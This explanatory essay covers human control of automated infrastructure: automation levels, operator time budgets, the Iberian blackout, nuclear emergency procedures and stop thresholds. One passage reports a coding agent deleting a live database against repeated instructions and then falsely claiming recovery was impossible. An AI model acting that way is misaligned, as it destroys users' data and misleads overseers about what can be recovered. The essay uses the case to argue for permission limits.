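The best-tested remedy is to automate less. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) used a simulated flying task to compare full automation with partial automation, in which the computer found the target but the pilot controlled the weapon's release. Participants responded faster to a monitoring task when automation was partial. *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* describes experiments by Kaber and Endsley in which people performed best with low to intermediate automation. Higher levels made it harder to recover from failures, while fully manual control increased workload.

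Onnasch and colleagues doubted that any single middle level of automation is best, because each increase seemed to bring both a benefit and a risk. The right choice then depends on how often the automation fails and how much worse people cope when it does. Suppose extra automation saves £100 on every normal day and fails on one day in 1,000. It saves £99,900 over the 999 normal days between failures, so it is worth having unless it adds more than £99,900 to the cost of each failure. A flood at the water works could easily cost more than that, even without counting injuries.

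Another option is to vary the degree of automation during a shift. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* describes a simulator that returns tasks to controllers when their vigilance falls. This could backfire if the operator is overloaded rather than bored. Among Griffiths's students with less automation, each one-point rise in workload halved the odds of resolving a missed conflict and added almost six seconds to response time.

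Clearer displays can help without taking work away from the automation. Amazu and colleagues divided their participants into four groups with increasing support. In the hardest exercise, a flood of alarms accompanied a cooling fault, and participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes. The table gives the chance of success estimated by two statistical models:

| Support | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
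|---|---|---|
| Unranked alarms, paper procedures | 22% | 31% |
| Ranked alarms, paper procedures | 52% | 38% |
| Ranked alarms, on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
| Ranked alarms, on-screen procedures, AI advice | 31% | 45% |

Ranking the alarms by importance significantly reduced the error rate. Moving the procedures to the screen and adding AI advice made no further significant difference, and the two models give conflicting results on whether these changes helped or did harm. Participants with AI advice reacted and restored the plant faster in the two easier exercises, so the advice helped least with the fault that people found hardest.

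Vu and colleagues also cite a nuclear power study in which operators supervised automation better when they could see which parts of it were running and how those parts worked together. The meta-analysis found no sign that better displays reduced the lumberjack effect, but it included too few experiments to rule out such a benefit.

Bainbridge recommended regular manual work and simulator training, but the evidence for both is less direct. Chen and colleagues analysed 212 reports of events at Chinese nuclear plants and identified training quality and stress as the main influences on loss of situation awareness. This supports good training in general but does not show which kind works. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis included an automation failure in participants' training.

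Manual control and simulator sessions exercise different skills. An hour of manual control in each shift would give the tank's operator practice in adjusting the level, but not in recognising a stuck meter, a fault that may not occur for years. A simulator can produce that fault without warning. A water company could measure the benefit by giving simulator sessions to some operators, then testing all of them several months later on a false reading they had not seen before.

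## What if the system moves faster than people can act?

An operator who understands a problem and has a working control can still be too late. The time budget is the time between the first detectable sign of a problem and the last moment at which action can prevent the harm. If the harm would come H minutes after the first sign, and an action needs e minutes to take effect, the last useful moment is H − e. The operator therefore succeeds only if

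time to detect + time to judge + time to choose + time to act + e ≤ H

Suppose the outlet of the water tank sticks shut and the crew needs three hours to deal with it. An hour passes before anyone compares the level with the flows. The crew then takes 30 minutes to judge which instrument is wrong and 10 minutes to choose a response. A technician needs another 75 minutes to drive to the site and close the inlet by hand, and the flow takes 5 minutes to stop. The tank will overflow in 2.5 hours, but the display shows 15, which would leave the crew 12 hours to spare. At 120 cubic metres an hour, 360 cubic metres enter the tank before the inflow stops. The tank had room for only 300, so 60 spill.

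A false reported state therefore gives the crew a false time budget, which may lead them to choose a slow method. If they had known they had 2.5 hours, they could have closed the inlet from the control room first and sent the technician afterwards. Small errors matter too, because the budget depends on the difference between two flows. If the outflow meter reads 100 cubic metres an hour when the true flow is 90, the volume rises by 30 cubic metres an hour instead of 20, and the tank fills in 10 hours instead of 15.

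### Process safety time

Engineers in the process industries do this calculation when they design a plant. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, take their definition from the international standard IEC 61511. Process safety time is the time between a failure and the hazardous event it would cause if the safety system did nothing. They estimate it with this formula:

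process safety time = (value at which harm occurs − alarm setting) / rate of change

The formula measures time from the alarm, while the standard measures it from the failure, which can come much earlier. With the outlet shut, the tank overflows 2.5 hours after the failure. But if its high-level alarm sounds at 900 cubic metres, the operator has only 100 / 120 of an hour, or 50 minutes. With the alarm, the crew no longer need an hour to notice the problem, but they still need two hours for the rest. To give them that, the alarm would have to sound at 1,000 − 2 × 120 = 760 cubic metres, so close to the usual level of 700 that it would often sound needlessly. A member of the committee responsible for the standard said on Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* (2025) that people often misuse the term, and that the committee was adding a separate one for how fast equipment must respond.

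Akintoye and Harrow cite an industry guideline, EEMUA 191, which recommends giving operators at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond to a safety alarm. They simulated three faults in a chemical plant: an overheating compressor, rising pressure in a distillation column and falling liquid at the column's base. All three left the operator much less time than that, so they concluded that an alarm could not count as protection against any of them. The protection has to come from an automatic shutdown instead.

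If a plant has both an alarm and an automatic shutdown, the two share the available time, according to the refining magazine PTQ (2025). If the tank's inlet closes automatically at 960 cubic metres, the operator has 30 minutes after the alarm at 900, and the valve has the remaining 20 minutes to close. *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022) gives the usual rule of thumb that an automatic safety function should take less than half the process safety time, and describes this as a judgement about how cautious to be.

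Even an operator with enough time may fail. For safety calculations, HSE gives a typical failure rate of one in ten when an operator has to act, and one in a hundred at best.

### Thirty minutes without an operator

Nuclear regulators go further and ask designers to assume that nobody will help at first. According to *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, safety systems should start automatically for any fault that develops in less than about 30 minutes. They should then keep the plant safe for about 30 minutes without human action. Operators may act sooner, but the safety case for faults the plant is designed to withstand should not depend on it. Operators should also be able to start a safety system early but not stop one that is responding correctly. At Three Mile Island, operators cut the emergency water supply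 while it was responding correctly.

ONR explains that the 30-minute rule assumes operators are most likely to make mistakes immediately after a fault begins, when they are under stress and facing many alarms. The 30 minutes is not a measurement of how long a diagnosis takes, so a designer who finds that diagnosis would take 45 minutes must allow 45. ONR also accepts less than 30 minutes for some simple tasks. A crane driver, for example, is already paying attention and can respond to every fault by stopping the crane.

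Regulators disagree about when the 30 minutes starts. ONR starts the clock when the operator receives an indication that a safety system is needed, whereas the association of western European regulators starts it at the initial fault. With the tank's outlet shut, the alarm at 900 cubic metres sounds after 100 minutes. On the association's definition, the operator's 30 minutes would run out 70 minutes before the alarm. For work outside the control room, the International Atomic Energy Agency gives 60 minutes as an example of a cautious assumption.

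Shorter response times need evidence that operators can meet them. In 1997, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviewed a change at an American plant that left operators 11.3 minutes to switch over the emergency cooling after a small leak. It found that the plant's owner did not have enough empirical evidence that the operators could do it in that time.

### How the voltage rose in Spain

On 28 April 2025, the electricity grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds. Bialek (2026) says 55 million people lost power and calls it Europe's largest blackout since 2003. Forty-nine experts from grid companies and regulators wrote the official findings, which ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, published as *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026).

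The collapse began with high voltage, which operators control through reactive power. Ordinary power does work, such as heating a room or turning a motor. Reactive power moves back and forth between the grid and the equipment connected to it, sustaining their electric and magnetic fields. Too much of it raises the voltage, and too little lowers it. A heavily loaded transmission line absorbs reactive power, while a lightly loaded one produces it. A shunt reactor is a large coil that absorbs reactive power, so connecting one lowers the voltage nearby. In Spain, operators connected and disconnected these reactors manually.

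In the half hour before the collapse, power and voltage twice began to swing back and forth. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* places the first oscillation between 12:03 and 12:08 and the second between 12:19 and 12:22. The first repeated about every 1.6 seconds, and the panel traced it to power electronics in southern Spain. The second repeated every five seconds as large areas of the European grid swung against each other.

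Spanish and French operators responded with an agreed procedure. They reconnected transmission lines, reduced exports to France and set the direct-current link between the countries to carry a fixed amount of power. The oscillations died down, but the lines now carried less power and the voltage rose. Operators had also disconnected some reactors while the oscillations were making the voltage dip. Red Eléctrica (2026), the Spanish grid operator, points out that the voltage stayed within the permitted limits throughout this period.

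According to Industrial News' *The Iberian blackout*, at about 12:26 the operator ordered more conventional generation, which could have absorbed reactive power. The grid collapsed about seven minutes later, before gas-fired power stations could start.

### The last 80 seconds

The voltage began its final rise at 12:32:00, when large solar and wind plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. Most Spanish renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage was. Suppose a solar farm produces 100 megawatts and absorbs 20 units of reactive power. If it halves its output, it absorbs only 10, and the other 10 remain on the grid and raise the voltage.

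| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltages begin to rise at many points on the grid |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 megawatts of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts begin disconnecting across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
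| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops |

Each disconnection made the next more likely. Protective devices disconnect generators when the voltage is too high. When a generator disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for the others.

At 12:32, about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. ENTSO-E found that operators could not connect the rest in time because manual switching took processing time. They had 79 seconds between the start of the voltage rise and the moment the grids began to lose synchronism, and 22 seconds from the first large disconnection. The 12-second delay that Griffiths and colleagues measured among students would have taken more than half of those 22 seconds.

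Automatic defences can respond fast enough to a problem like this, but they failed too. Both countries had systems that disconnect customers when a shortage of generation makes the grid's frequency fall. Power Magazine reports that these worked as designed but could not stop the collapse, because their designers had prepared for too little generation rather than too much voltage. Disconnecting customers can even raise the voltage further, since it leaves the lines more lightly loaded.

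### What the operators could not see

According to pv magazine, the operators had no live display of the gap between the reactive power generators were required to absorb and the amount they were absorbing. Several large conventional generators met their requirements less than 75 per cent of the time. An operator who assumed they were all complying would have overestimated how much more voltage rise the grid could handle.

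Operators also could not see most small solar installations. Local network companies had no live production data for units below 1 megawatt, most of which are on roofs. Data from two manufacturers of inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid, show that many of these units disconnected when the voltage rose. Partly because of these disconnections, demand from local networks grew by about 317 megawatts between 12:32:00 and the first large disconnection. As in Australia, operators could measure only net demand. The panel could not establish why some generators had disconnected, because the data were missing.

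Even with an accurate reading of the voltage on the high-voltage side of the Granada transformer, an operator would have had no reason to expect the transformer to disconnect. ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a presentation of the panel's earlier factual report, puts that voltage at 417.9 kilovolts at the time of disconnection, below both the usual European limit of 420 and Spain's limit of 435.

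### When the time budget began

Better displays would have made little difference in the last 79 seconds, but they might have helped earlier. The voltage began to vary significantly at 10:30, two hours before the collapse. If that was the first detectable sign, the operators had enough time to start additional generators.

*Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American research institute EPRI, argues that there were several warnings that morning. Iberdrola and Endesa, two electricity companies with power stations in Spain, paid for the review, so they had an interest in how it described the grid operator. The review counts more than 100 manual switching actions that affected voltage that morning. Operators switched one reactor in the south six times in three hours, and at one point disconnected 17 reactors within ten minutes. Around 10:30, high voltage caused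 some large customers to disconnect, but the operators did not move the grid into a more cautious state.

Rapid switching also made the operators' information out of date. Software that predicts the effect of the next fault typically runs every 5 to 15 minutes, so after 17 switching actions in ten minutes, its last result no longer matches the grid. EPRI could not determine which tools the Spanish control room had or what they showed.

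Authority may also have been a problem. In recorded calls, the operators said that the south had too few generators able to control voltage, and that the market's ranking of generators by price limited their ability to add more. EPRI could not tell whether they believed they were allowed to override that ranking. Red Eléctrica maintains that it followed the rules before, during and after the blackout. Both accounts could be true if the rules discouraged operators from acting early.

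### The case for automatic reactors

Because people were too slow to switch shunt reactors during the blackout, the panel reconsidered whether people should do it at all. Power Magazine reports a recommendation that grid operators control the reactors automatically. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) gives a more cautious version, in which operators should analyse such situations in detail and consider a common European approach where appropriate. The recommendations are voluntary, but they point towards automating a control that people had held. Bainbridge gave similar advice for failures that unfold within seconds.

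Other countries already automate this switching. EPRI reports that France's grid operator automatically switches about half of its equipment of this kind. In Sweden in 2022, a fault lasted seven seconds and 35 devices switched automatically in quick succession, which helped prevent a collapse. The panel's simulations indicate that a larger reserve of reactive power could have stopped the Spanish cascade, but they do not prove that switching the existing reactors automatically would have been enough.

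The result would have depended on the controller's settings. A controller near Granada set to connect a reactor at 420 kilovolts would not have acted before the first disconnection, because the voltage there was 417.9. At the two substations near Badajoz, the last readings before the second disconnection were between 429.9 and 434.0, so a controller using Spain's limit of 435 would not have acted there. A controller with a lower setting would act earlier but might switch reactors too often. It must also avoid reacting to every swing of an oscillation. If it had waited ten seconds (two cycles of the slower oscillation), it could still have acted within the 57 seconds before the Granada transformer disconnected.

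Automatic reactors also have limits that no setting can remove. A reactor is either connected or not, so it changes the voltage in steps, whereas a suitable generator can adjust continuously. EPRI therefore says that grids often use automatic switching alongside faster equipment.

### Four kinds of oversight

People can still have a role when the fastest decisions are automated. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) describes four ways to divide work between people and AI in infrastructure. The scheme can also be used for simpler automation, and the last column of the table applies it to voltage control.

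| Mode | Person's role | Suggested use | Example in voltage control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | None during routine operation | Responses too fast for people | Connecting reactors within seconds |
| Human on the loop | Supervises and can interrupt | Stable operation | Watching the remaining reactor capacity |
| Human in the loop | Must approve each action | Decisions with serious consequences | Reconnecting transmission lines |
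| Human in command | Sets goals, limits and rules | Crises and unexpected events | Setting voltage limits and minimum reserves |

Sharma and Pursiainen expect a system to use several modes at once and to switch between them. They accept full automation where people are physically too slow, provided the design includes safeguards and a fallback. They base their argument on earlier research and standards, and did not test the scheme in a control room.

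The scheme is hardest to apply when a decision is both urgent and dangerous. Connecting the wrong reactors can destabilise a grid, which suggests requiring approval, but only 22 seconds passed between the first large disconnection and the loss of step. Speed has to take priority in such a case because approval could come too late to prevent a collapse. The danger is instead a reason to test the automation more thoroughly beforehand.

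Sharma and Pursiainen put people in command during crises because crises involve uncertainty and difficult trade-offs. That suits restoring power, which took hours, but the collapse was over before anyone could have made a strategic decision. In a crisis that short, people can command only through rules they wrote beforehand.

### Does setting limits count as control?

Under the tracking and tracing account, an automatic reactor can be under meaningful human control, as can the float that opens a tank's relief valve. The reactor would respond to dangerously high voltage more reliably than an operator who cannot reach the switch in time. Automating it would shift control from the operator on shift to the engineers and regulators who choose the settings.

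But the Iberian blackout shows that controls set in advance can also fail. People had chosen the fixed ratio for renewable plants, the 435-kilovolt limit and the settings at which generators disconnected. Some generators disconnected below the voltages they were required to withstand, and some conventional plants seemed to be using the manufacturer's default settings for voltage support. Nobody had made sure these choices worked together. The panel recommended checking protective settings and investigating every unexpected disconnection in normal operation, so that engineers can find a bad setting before it contributes to a blackout.

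Decisions made in advance can also be too slow. Spain's renewable plants were technically able to help control the voltage, but the rules did not require them to. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) notes that the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had identified this problem and was waiting for regulators to approve a change. In July 2026, more than a year after the blackout, Red Eléctrica (2026) was still calling for faster approval of individual renewable plants under the revised rules.

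Spain's grid operator has prepared by keeping more gas-fired power stations running. Their average daily minimum output has risen by about 40 per cent, according to Bloomberg's *EU Calls on Spain to Cut Gas Use for Stability Post-Blackout* (2026). The European Commission wants Spain to replace this emergency measure with better grids and more storage. MITECO, the Spanish ministry responsible for energy, has announced €615 million of grid investment that it expects to save about €450 million a year, partly by reducing the need for gas plants. Keeping extra plants running gives operators a larger margin, but customers pay for it every day, even when nothing goes wrong.

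With automatic reactors, the operator on shift would still have work to do but would need different information. If the reactors hold the voltage steady while their spare capacity runs out, a display of the voltage alone will hide the problem, just as a controller can hide a leak by opening the tank's inlet. An alarm that sounds when 80 per cent of the reactor capacity is connected might give the operator an hour to start another generator or reduce the power flowing between regions before the reserve runs out. If the operator sees only the voltage, the first sign of trouble may come after the last reactor is connected, when there are again only seconds left to act.

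## How should an operator act without knowing the state?

When the tank's outlet stuck, the crew took three hours to respond and spent 30 minutes of that judging which instrument was wrong. The tank overflowed by 60 cubic metres, the amount that flows in during 30 minutes. If they had sent the technician to close the inlet first and argued about the instruments during the drive, the tank would have filled to the brim without spilling. They could have acted before knowing the cause, because closing the inlet stops the level rising whether the outlet has shut or the inflow meter is reading low.

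### Procedures based on symptoms

American nuclear plants rewrote their emergency procedures on this principle after the accident at Three Mile Island. Lochbaum (2016) writes in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants* that under the older procedures, workers had to identify the cause of an accident before they knew which steps to follow. Even workers who got the cause right had little help if the equipment named in the procedure was broken. In December 1982, the regulator required every plant to submit a package for upgrading its procedures, according to the NRC's *Task HF4*.

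Under the new procedures, the crew watches a few vital functions and restores any that is failing, whatever the cause. Nuclear Engineering International describes procedures of this type for boiling-water reactors, which start from instrument readings and are not limited to accidents analyzed in advance.

*Safety Analysis Background for Farley Units 1 & 2*, a 1985 document written for a plant in Alabama, lists six safety functions in order of priority: keeping the chain reaction shut down, cooling the core, carrying heat away through the steam generators, keeping the reactor vessel and its pipes intact, keeping the containment building intact, and keeping the amount of water in the reactor system within normal limits. For each function, the crew follows a "status tree", a short series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a colour. Red means the function is in jeopardy and the crew must act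 immediately. Orange means the crew must act promptly, yellow means the crew decides whether to act, and green means no action is needed.

The tree for core cooling uses temperature sensors at the point where water leaves the core, and has three questions:

1. Do at least five sensors read above 1,200°F (about 650°C)? If so, the result is red, because most of the liquid water has gone. The tree requires five because a single sensor can fail by reading too high.
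2. If not, is the water more than 23°F (13°C) below its boiling point at the current pressure? If so, the result is green.
3. If not, do at least five sensors read above 700°F (about 370°C)? If so, the result is orange. Otherwise it is yellow.

A crew can answer these questions without knowing whether a pipe has burst, a valve has stuck or a pump has failed. Answering the second question would have revealed the boiling at Three Mile Island. The document says to maintain the emergency water supply when there is boiling, whatever the level in the pressuriser. That level misled the crew at Three Mile Island. In the Farley scheme, it belongs to the sixth function and so cannot take priority over core cooling.

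The crew checks the trees in order of priority. If they find a red, they stop what they are doing and restore that function. If they find an orange, they check the remaining trees before acting on it, in case one is red. They therefore deal with a red for the containment building before an orange for core cooling.

The scheme also allows for unreliable readings. When conditions inside the containment building are harsh enough to make the instruments less accurate, the required margin below boiling rises from 13°C to 105°C at one unit and 124°C at the other. A larger margin makes the crew less likely to miss boiling water but more likely to respond when the water is cool enough. The plant planned modifications to reduce both margins to about 43°C.

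Crews still try to diagnose the accident. They first check that the automatic safety equipment is working, then look for the cause and follow the recovery procedure for it, while continuing to monitor the trees. The trees are a last resort for combinations of failures that the other procedures do not cover.

The technical report *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines* warned that different accidents can produce similar symptoms and lead operators to respond ineffectively. In a water network, for example, falling pressure may mean that a main has burst or that firefighters are drawing water. Shutting off the district would be right if a main had burst but dangerous if firefighters were using the water. Operators can safely act on a symptom alone only if the same action suits every likely cause.

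### The threshold for stopping

Stopping a system unnecessarily also costs something, so an operator needs to know how likely trouble must be to justify it. Let p be the probability of trouble, C the cost of an unneeded stop, and L the extra cost of failing to make a needed one. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, and carrying on has an expected cost of pL. The operator should therefore stop if

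pL > (1 − p)C, which means p > C / (C + L)

Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not.

Suppose an unneeded stop at the water works costs €10,000 and failing to make a needed one costs €990,000. Stopping the inflow has the lower expected cost when the chance that a stop is needed is above 10,000 / (10,000 + 990,000), or 1 per cent. The operator should therefore stop the inflow even if there is a 98 per cent chance that nothing is wrong.

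If the probability of trouble is only 0.5 per cent, the expected cost is €4,950 for carrying on and €9,950 for stopping. A conclusive check that costs €500 would let the operator stop only when necessary, saving €4,450 on average compared with carrying on. Even if the check missed one real fault in ten, but never raised a false alarm, the expected cost would be 500 + 0.0005 × 990,000 = €995, still far below €4,950.

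A check therefore creates two probability thresholds, which Pauker and Kassirer derived for medicine in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Below the lower threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. For a conclusive €500 check on the tank, the thresholds are about 0.05 per cent, where pL equals 500, and 95 per cent, where (1 − p)C equals 500. Between them, the operator should check before deciding.

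This assumes that the result will arrive in time. If the tank would overflow before the technician reached it, the operator must choose between stopping and carrying on, and the 1 per cent threshold applies again. The operator can avoid that choice by taking a cheaper action first. If closing the inlet for an hour costs €1,000, the threshold for doing so is about 0.1 per cent, so the operator can close it on much weaker evidence and then send the technician.

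### Where the rule fails

The operator may not know the probability, especially for a fault that has never happened before. If reasonable guesses range from 0.2 to 3 per cent, the operator cannot tell whether to stop, but the €500 check is worth making at any probability in that range.

A long-run average failure rate can also be misleading, because failures often cluster. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) examined records of AI coding agents and found that an agent's recent errors helped predict later ones. The analysis was exploratory, and one of its two tests covered only 78 sessions containing 52 errors. The gauge at Buncefield had stuck 14 times in just over three months, so its average failure rate over several years would have been a poor guide to whether it would stick the next night.

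The probability and the loss must also refer to the same event. If p is the probability that the outlet has stuck, L must be the average loss when it sticks, including the times when an alarm prevents a flood. Djulbegovic and colleagues describe a similar mistake in medicine, where doctors deciding whether to prevent a second blood clot may count the same risk twice by treating the clot as both the disease and the harm. In such cases, Djulbegovic and colleagues treat the underlying condition as certain and calculate how high the risk of the harm must be to justify treatment.

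Irreversible harm is harder to fit into the rule, which minimises the average cost over many decisions. The rule treats one flood as equivalent to 99 unneeded stops. That may be reasonable for a company that can pay for the damage, but savings on other days do not compensate for a death. Raising L to €9.9 million lowers the threshold to about 0.1 per cent, but people may disagree about the figure. A low threshold is no longer the cautious choice if stopping could also kill someone, as it could in a hospital.

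False alarms are a problem even when the costs and probabilities are right. An operator who stops whenever the probability is just over 1 per cent will stop unnecessarily about 99 times in 100, and colleagues may begin to ignore the warnings. Roulston and Smith (2004) modelled this effect for weather forecasts in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, assuming that people respond less often when forecasters issue warnings at lower probabilities. They counted a cost of C for every response, needed or not, so the usual threshold in their model is C/L, which is almost the same as C/(C + L) when C is much smaller than L.

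With C/L at 1 per cent, the best threshold for a warning could rise to about 30 per cent. In that version of the model, about 40 per cent of people respond when the warning threshold is 1 per cent, and 79 per cent respond when it is 30 per cent. The higher threshold cut expected costs by more than half, but this was the most favourable case. The saving fell below 5 per cent when confident forecasts were rare and people had little patience with false alarms. Roulston and Smith assumed the relationship between false alarms and compliance rather than measuring it, so a water company should not simply adopt their 30 per cent. It could instead ask for a cheap check at low probabilities and say "stop" only at higher ones, which would reduce false alarms without ignoring weak evidence.

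### Why some systems have no safe state

The threshold rule assumes that stopping prevents the harm. This is true if the system has a safe state, a condition in which it can stay without causing serious harm. A single pump is usually safe once it is switched off. Closing the tank's inlet prevents a flood, but if the outlet is actually open and passing 100 cubic metres an hour, the tank's 700 cubic metres will run out in seven hours and customers will lose their water. Closing the inlet is therefore safe only for those seven hours, which is long enough to send a technician.

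Shutting down an entire power grid causes the blackout its operators are trying to prevent, and restoring supply takes hours of work. They can instead disconnect some customers to keep supplying the rest. A hospital cannot safely switch off the power to its ventilators either. It can move to a backup generator, but only until the generator fails or runs out of fuel.

A reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down. The *Safety Analysis Background for Farley Units 1 & 2* explains that its power quickly drops to a few per cent of normal, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat. In a reactor that normally produces 1,500 megawatts of heat, 3 per cent is 45 megawatts, enough to destroy the fuel if nothing carries the heat away. The safe state therefore has to include a working cooling system.

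Designers also have to choose what each valve does when it loses power or a signal. A valve that closes by default protects against a leak, but it may cut off a flow needed elsewhere. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan, this kind of default helped disable the cooling of Unit 1.

### The isolation condenser at Fukushima

Unit 1 at Fukushima Dai-ichi had two isolation condensers, which cool a reactor without pumps. Steam from the reactor condenses in pipes that run through a tank of water, then flows back as water. *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, a chapter of the Japanese government inquiry's interim report of December 2011, describes what happened to the condensers on 11 March that year.

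Both condensers started automatically at 14:52, six minutes after the earthquake. The crew judged that the condensers were cooling the reactor faster than the permitted 55°C an hour, so they stopped both and then ran only one, opening and closing a single valve to control the pressure. The valve was probably closed when the tsunami knocked out the power at about 15:37.

Each condenser had a circuit designed to close all the valves if a pipe broke, because a broken pipe could release radioactive steam. The circuit detected a break by the loss of an electric current. The flooding cut off battery power, which interrupted the same current, so the valves began to close as if a pipe had burst. The Science Council of Japan (2017) estimates that the valves closed almost completely and the condensers did not work from then on. The inquiry thought that some valves had stopped partway, because they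 needed 20 to 30 seconds to close and lost their own power before they finished.

The crew did not realise that the valves had closed by default. The indicator lamps were dark, and nobody could remember whether the control valve had been open. The emergency procedures were written for working instruments and controls. A working condenser would have blown steam noisily out of two vents in the wall, but no one went to look. Nobody on the shift had used the condenser before that day.

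The crew and the site's emergency centre did have a symptom to act on. At 16:42, a water-level gauge began working again and showed the level falling by 60 centimetres in 14 minutes. At 17:15, engineers in the emergency centre calculated that the top of the fuel would be exposed within an hour. The inquiry concluded that they should have realised from this they needed another way to inject water, whatever they believed about the condenser. But the emergency centre still believed the condenser was working and worried more about Unit 2.

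The crew had a diesel fire pump ready by 17:30, but it could not push water into the reactor while the pressure inside was high. To lower the pressure, they had to open a relief valve, which required 120 volts from batteries. They needed the emergency centre's help to get the batteries, and the inquiry found no sign that anyone there tried to collect them that evening.

At 18:18, two lamps came back on and showed that valves were shut. The crew opened them and saw a little steam, which soon stopped. They closed one valve again at 18:25 because they feared that the condenser's tank was short of water and its pipes might break. The emergency centre recorded the opening but not the closing. The inquiry found that closing the valve made almost no difference, because the condenser was hardly working. Starting another water supply earlier might not have saved the core either, since the inquiry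 considered it highly possible that the fuel was already exposed by 17:50.

The site superintendent, Masao Yoshida, had at first responded well to the uncertainty. At 16:45 he could not confirm that water was reaching the reactors, so he assumed it was not and reported a loss of emergency cooling. He withdrew the report ten minutes later because the water level gauge at Unit 1 had started working, although it showed the level falling. He reported the emergency again at 17:12, after the reading disappeared.

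The government also waited for details. At about 17:42, the industry minister and nuclear safety officials asked the prime minister to approve an emergency declaration, but he questioned them about the reactors and the law and then left for another meeting. The declaration came at 19:03. The Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations concluded in its *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012) that declaring the emergency should have taken priority over finding out more.

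### Partial and reversible actions

An operator can often do something between stopping completely and carrying on. Suppose a 1,000-cubic-metre tank contains 700 cubic metres, and the operator cannot tell whether the outlet is shut or passing 100 cubic metres an hour. Leaving the inflow at 120 an hour risks an overflow in 2.5 hours, and closing the inlet risks an empty tank in seven. Cutting the inflow to 30 gives the operator ten hours in either case. If the outlet is shut, the remaining 300 cubic metres of space fill at 30 an hour, and if it is open, the 700 cubic metres in the tank fall by 70 an hour. The cut also helps the operator work out whether the outlet is open, because a working gauge will show within about 25 minutes whether the level is rising or falling.

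The table compares four actions of this kind.

| Action | What the operator must know first | How to confirm the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce load | Which quantity is out of range, and whether less load will correct it | The quantity moves back towards normal |
| Isolate a section | Roughly where the fault is, and what depends on that section | Flow into the section stops and everything else keeps its supply |
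| Freeze changes | Whether the process can safely continue as it is | A log outside the automation shows no new changes, and the process stays steady |
| Revert to a known configuration | Which settings worked before, and whether they suit present conditions | The running settings match the saved copy and the process behaves normally |

Reducing load can ease a problem or make it worse, so an operator needs to know which it will do. Disconnecting customers would have relieved Ohio's overloaded lines in 2003, but in Spain it could have raised voltage that was already too high. The crew at Fukushima's Unit 3, which still had battery power, switched off equipment they did not need so that the cooling systems could run longer. They could do this safely because they knew which equipment the cooling depended on.

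Isolating a section can cut off something essential, as happened when the valves on the Unit 1 condensers closed. Before closing the valves around a burst water main, an operator needs to know whether a hospital is on that section and, if so, whether it has another supply. A pressure gauge beyond the closed valves can show whether the rest of the network is still receiving water.

Freezing changes is useful when a recent change, such as a software update, probably caused the trouble. It does not stop a process that is already leading to harm. If the operator freezes every setting at the water works while the outlet is shut, the tank will still overflow.

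A freeze must also be enforceable. Yan and colleagues recount that in July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite repeated instructions restricting changes. The agent still had permission to write to the database, and removing that permission would have prevented the deletion. Yan and colleagues regard restricting permissions and keeping the agent's working environment separate from live systems as the first line of defence.

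After deleting the database, the agent wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. An operator who believed it might have given up on a recovery that was still possible. Somebody with separate access to the backups should therefore test whether they can be restored. In physical systems, reverting the settings does not always undo their effects. Restoring last week's settings to the tank's controller, for example, does not remove the water that has entered since.

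An action that can be reversed now may become irreversible later. At 21:30, the Unit 1 crew noticed that the lamp for the closed condenser valve was fading. They reopened the valve, partly because they feared they would soon be unable to.

Switching to a replacement system can be irreversible too, if the old system will not restart. At Fukushima Daiichi's Unit 3, the crew shut down a working cooling system by hand before preparing another way to inject water, and the reactor received no water for more than six hours. Crews at the neighbouring Daini station generally confirmed that the replacement worked before they switched. This was easier at Daini because it still had outside power. The Investigation Committee judged Daiichi's response inappropriate even allowing for that difference.

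## Which controls still work when the automation or its network fails?

An operator can choose the right action and still fail because the control for it does not work. At Buncefield, for example, nobody had connected the emergency stop button. At the water works, the operator can stop the tank's inflow by sending a command through the automation, operating the inlet valve on site, or isolating the tank with a hand valve further up the pipe.

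### Three routes and what they share

| Route | At the tank | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Command through the automation | Click "close inlet" in the control room | Control-room computer, login, network, site controller, power, valve motor |
| Local control | Press the button on the panel beside the valve | Somebody on site, a way in, power, valve motor and sometimes the site controller |
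| Physical isolation | Turn the hand valve further up the pipe | Somebody on site, a way in and a valve that still turns |

Isolation is the crudest control. On a grid it means opening a breaker, and on a computer network it can mean unplugging a cable. It cuts off everything beyond that point, so it is suitable only if the equipment there has a safe state without power or a network connection.

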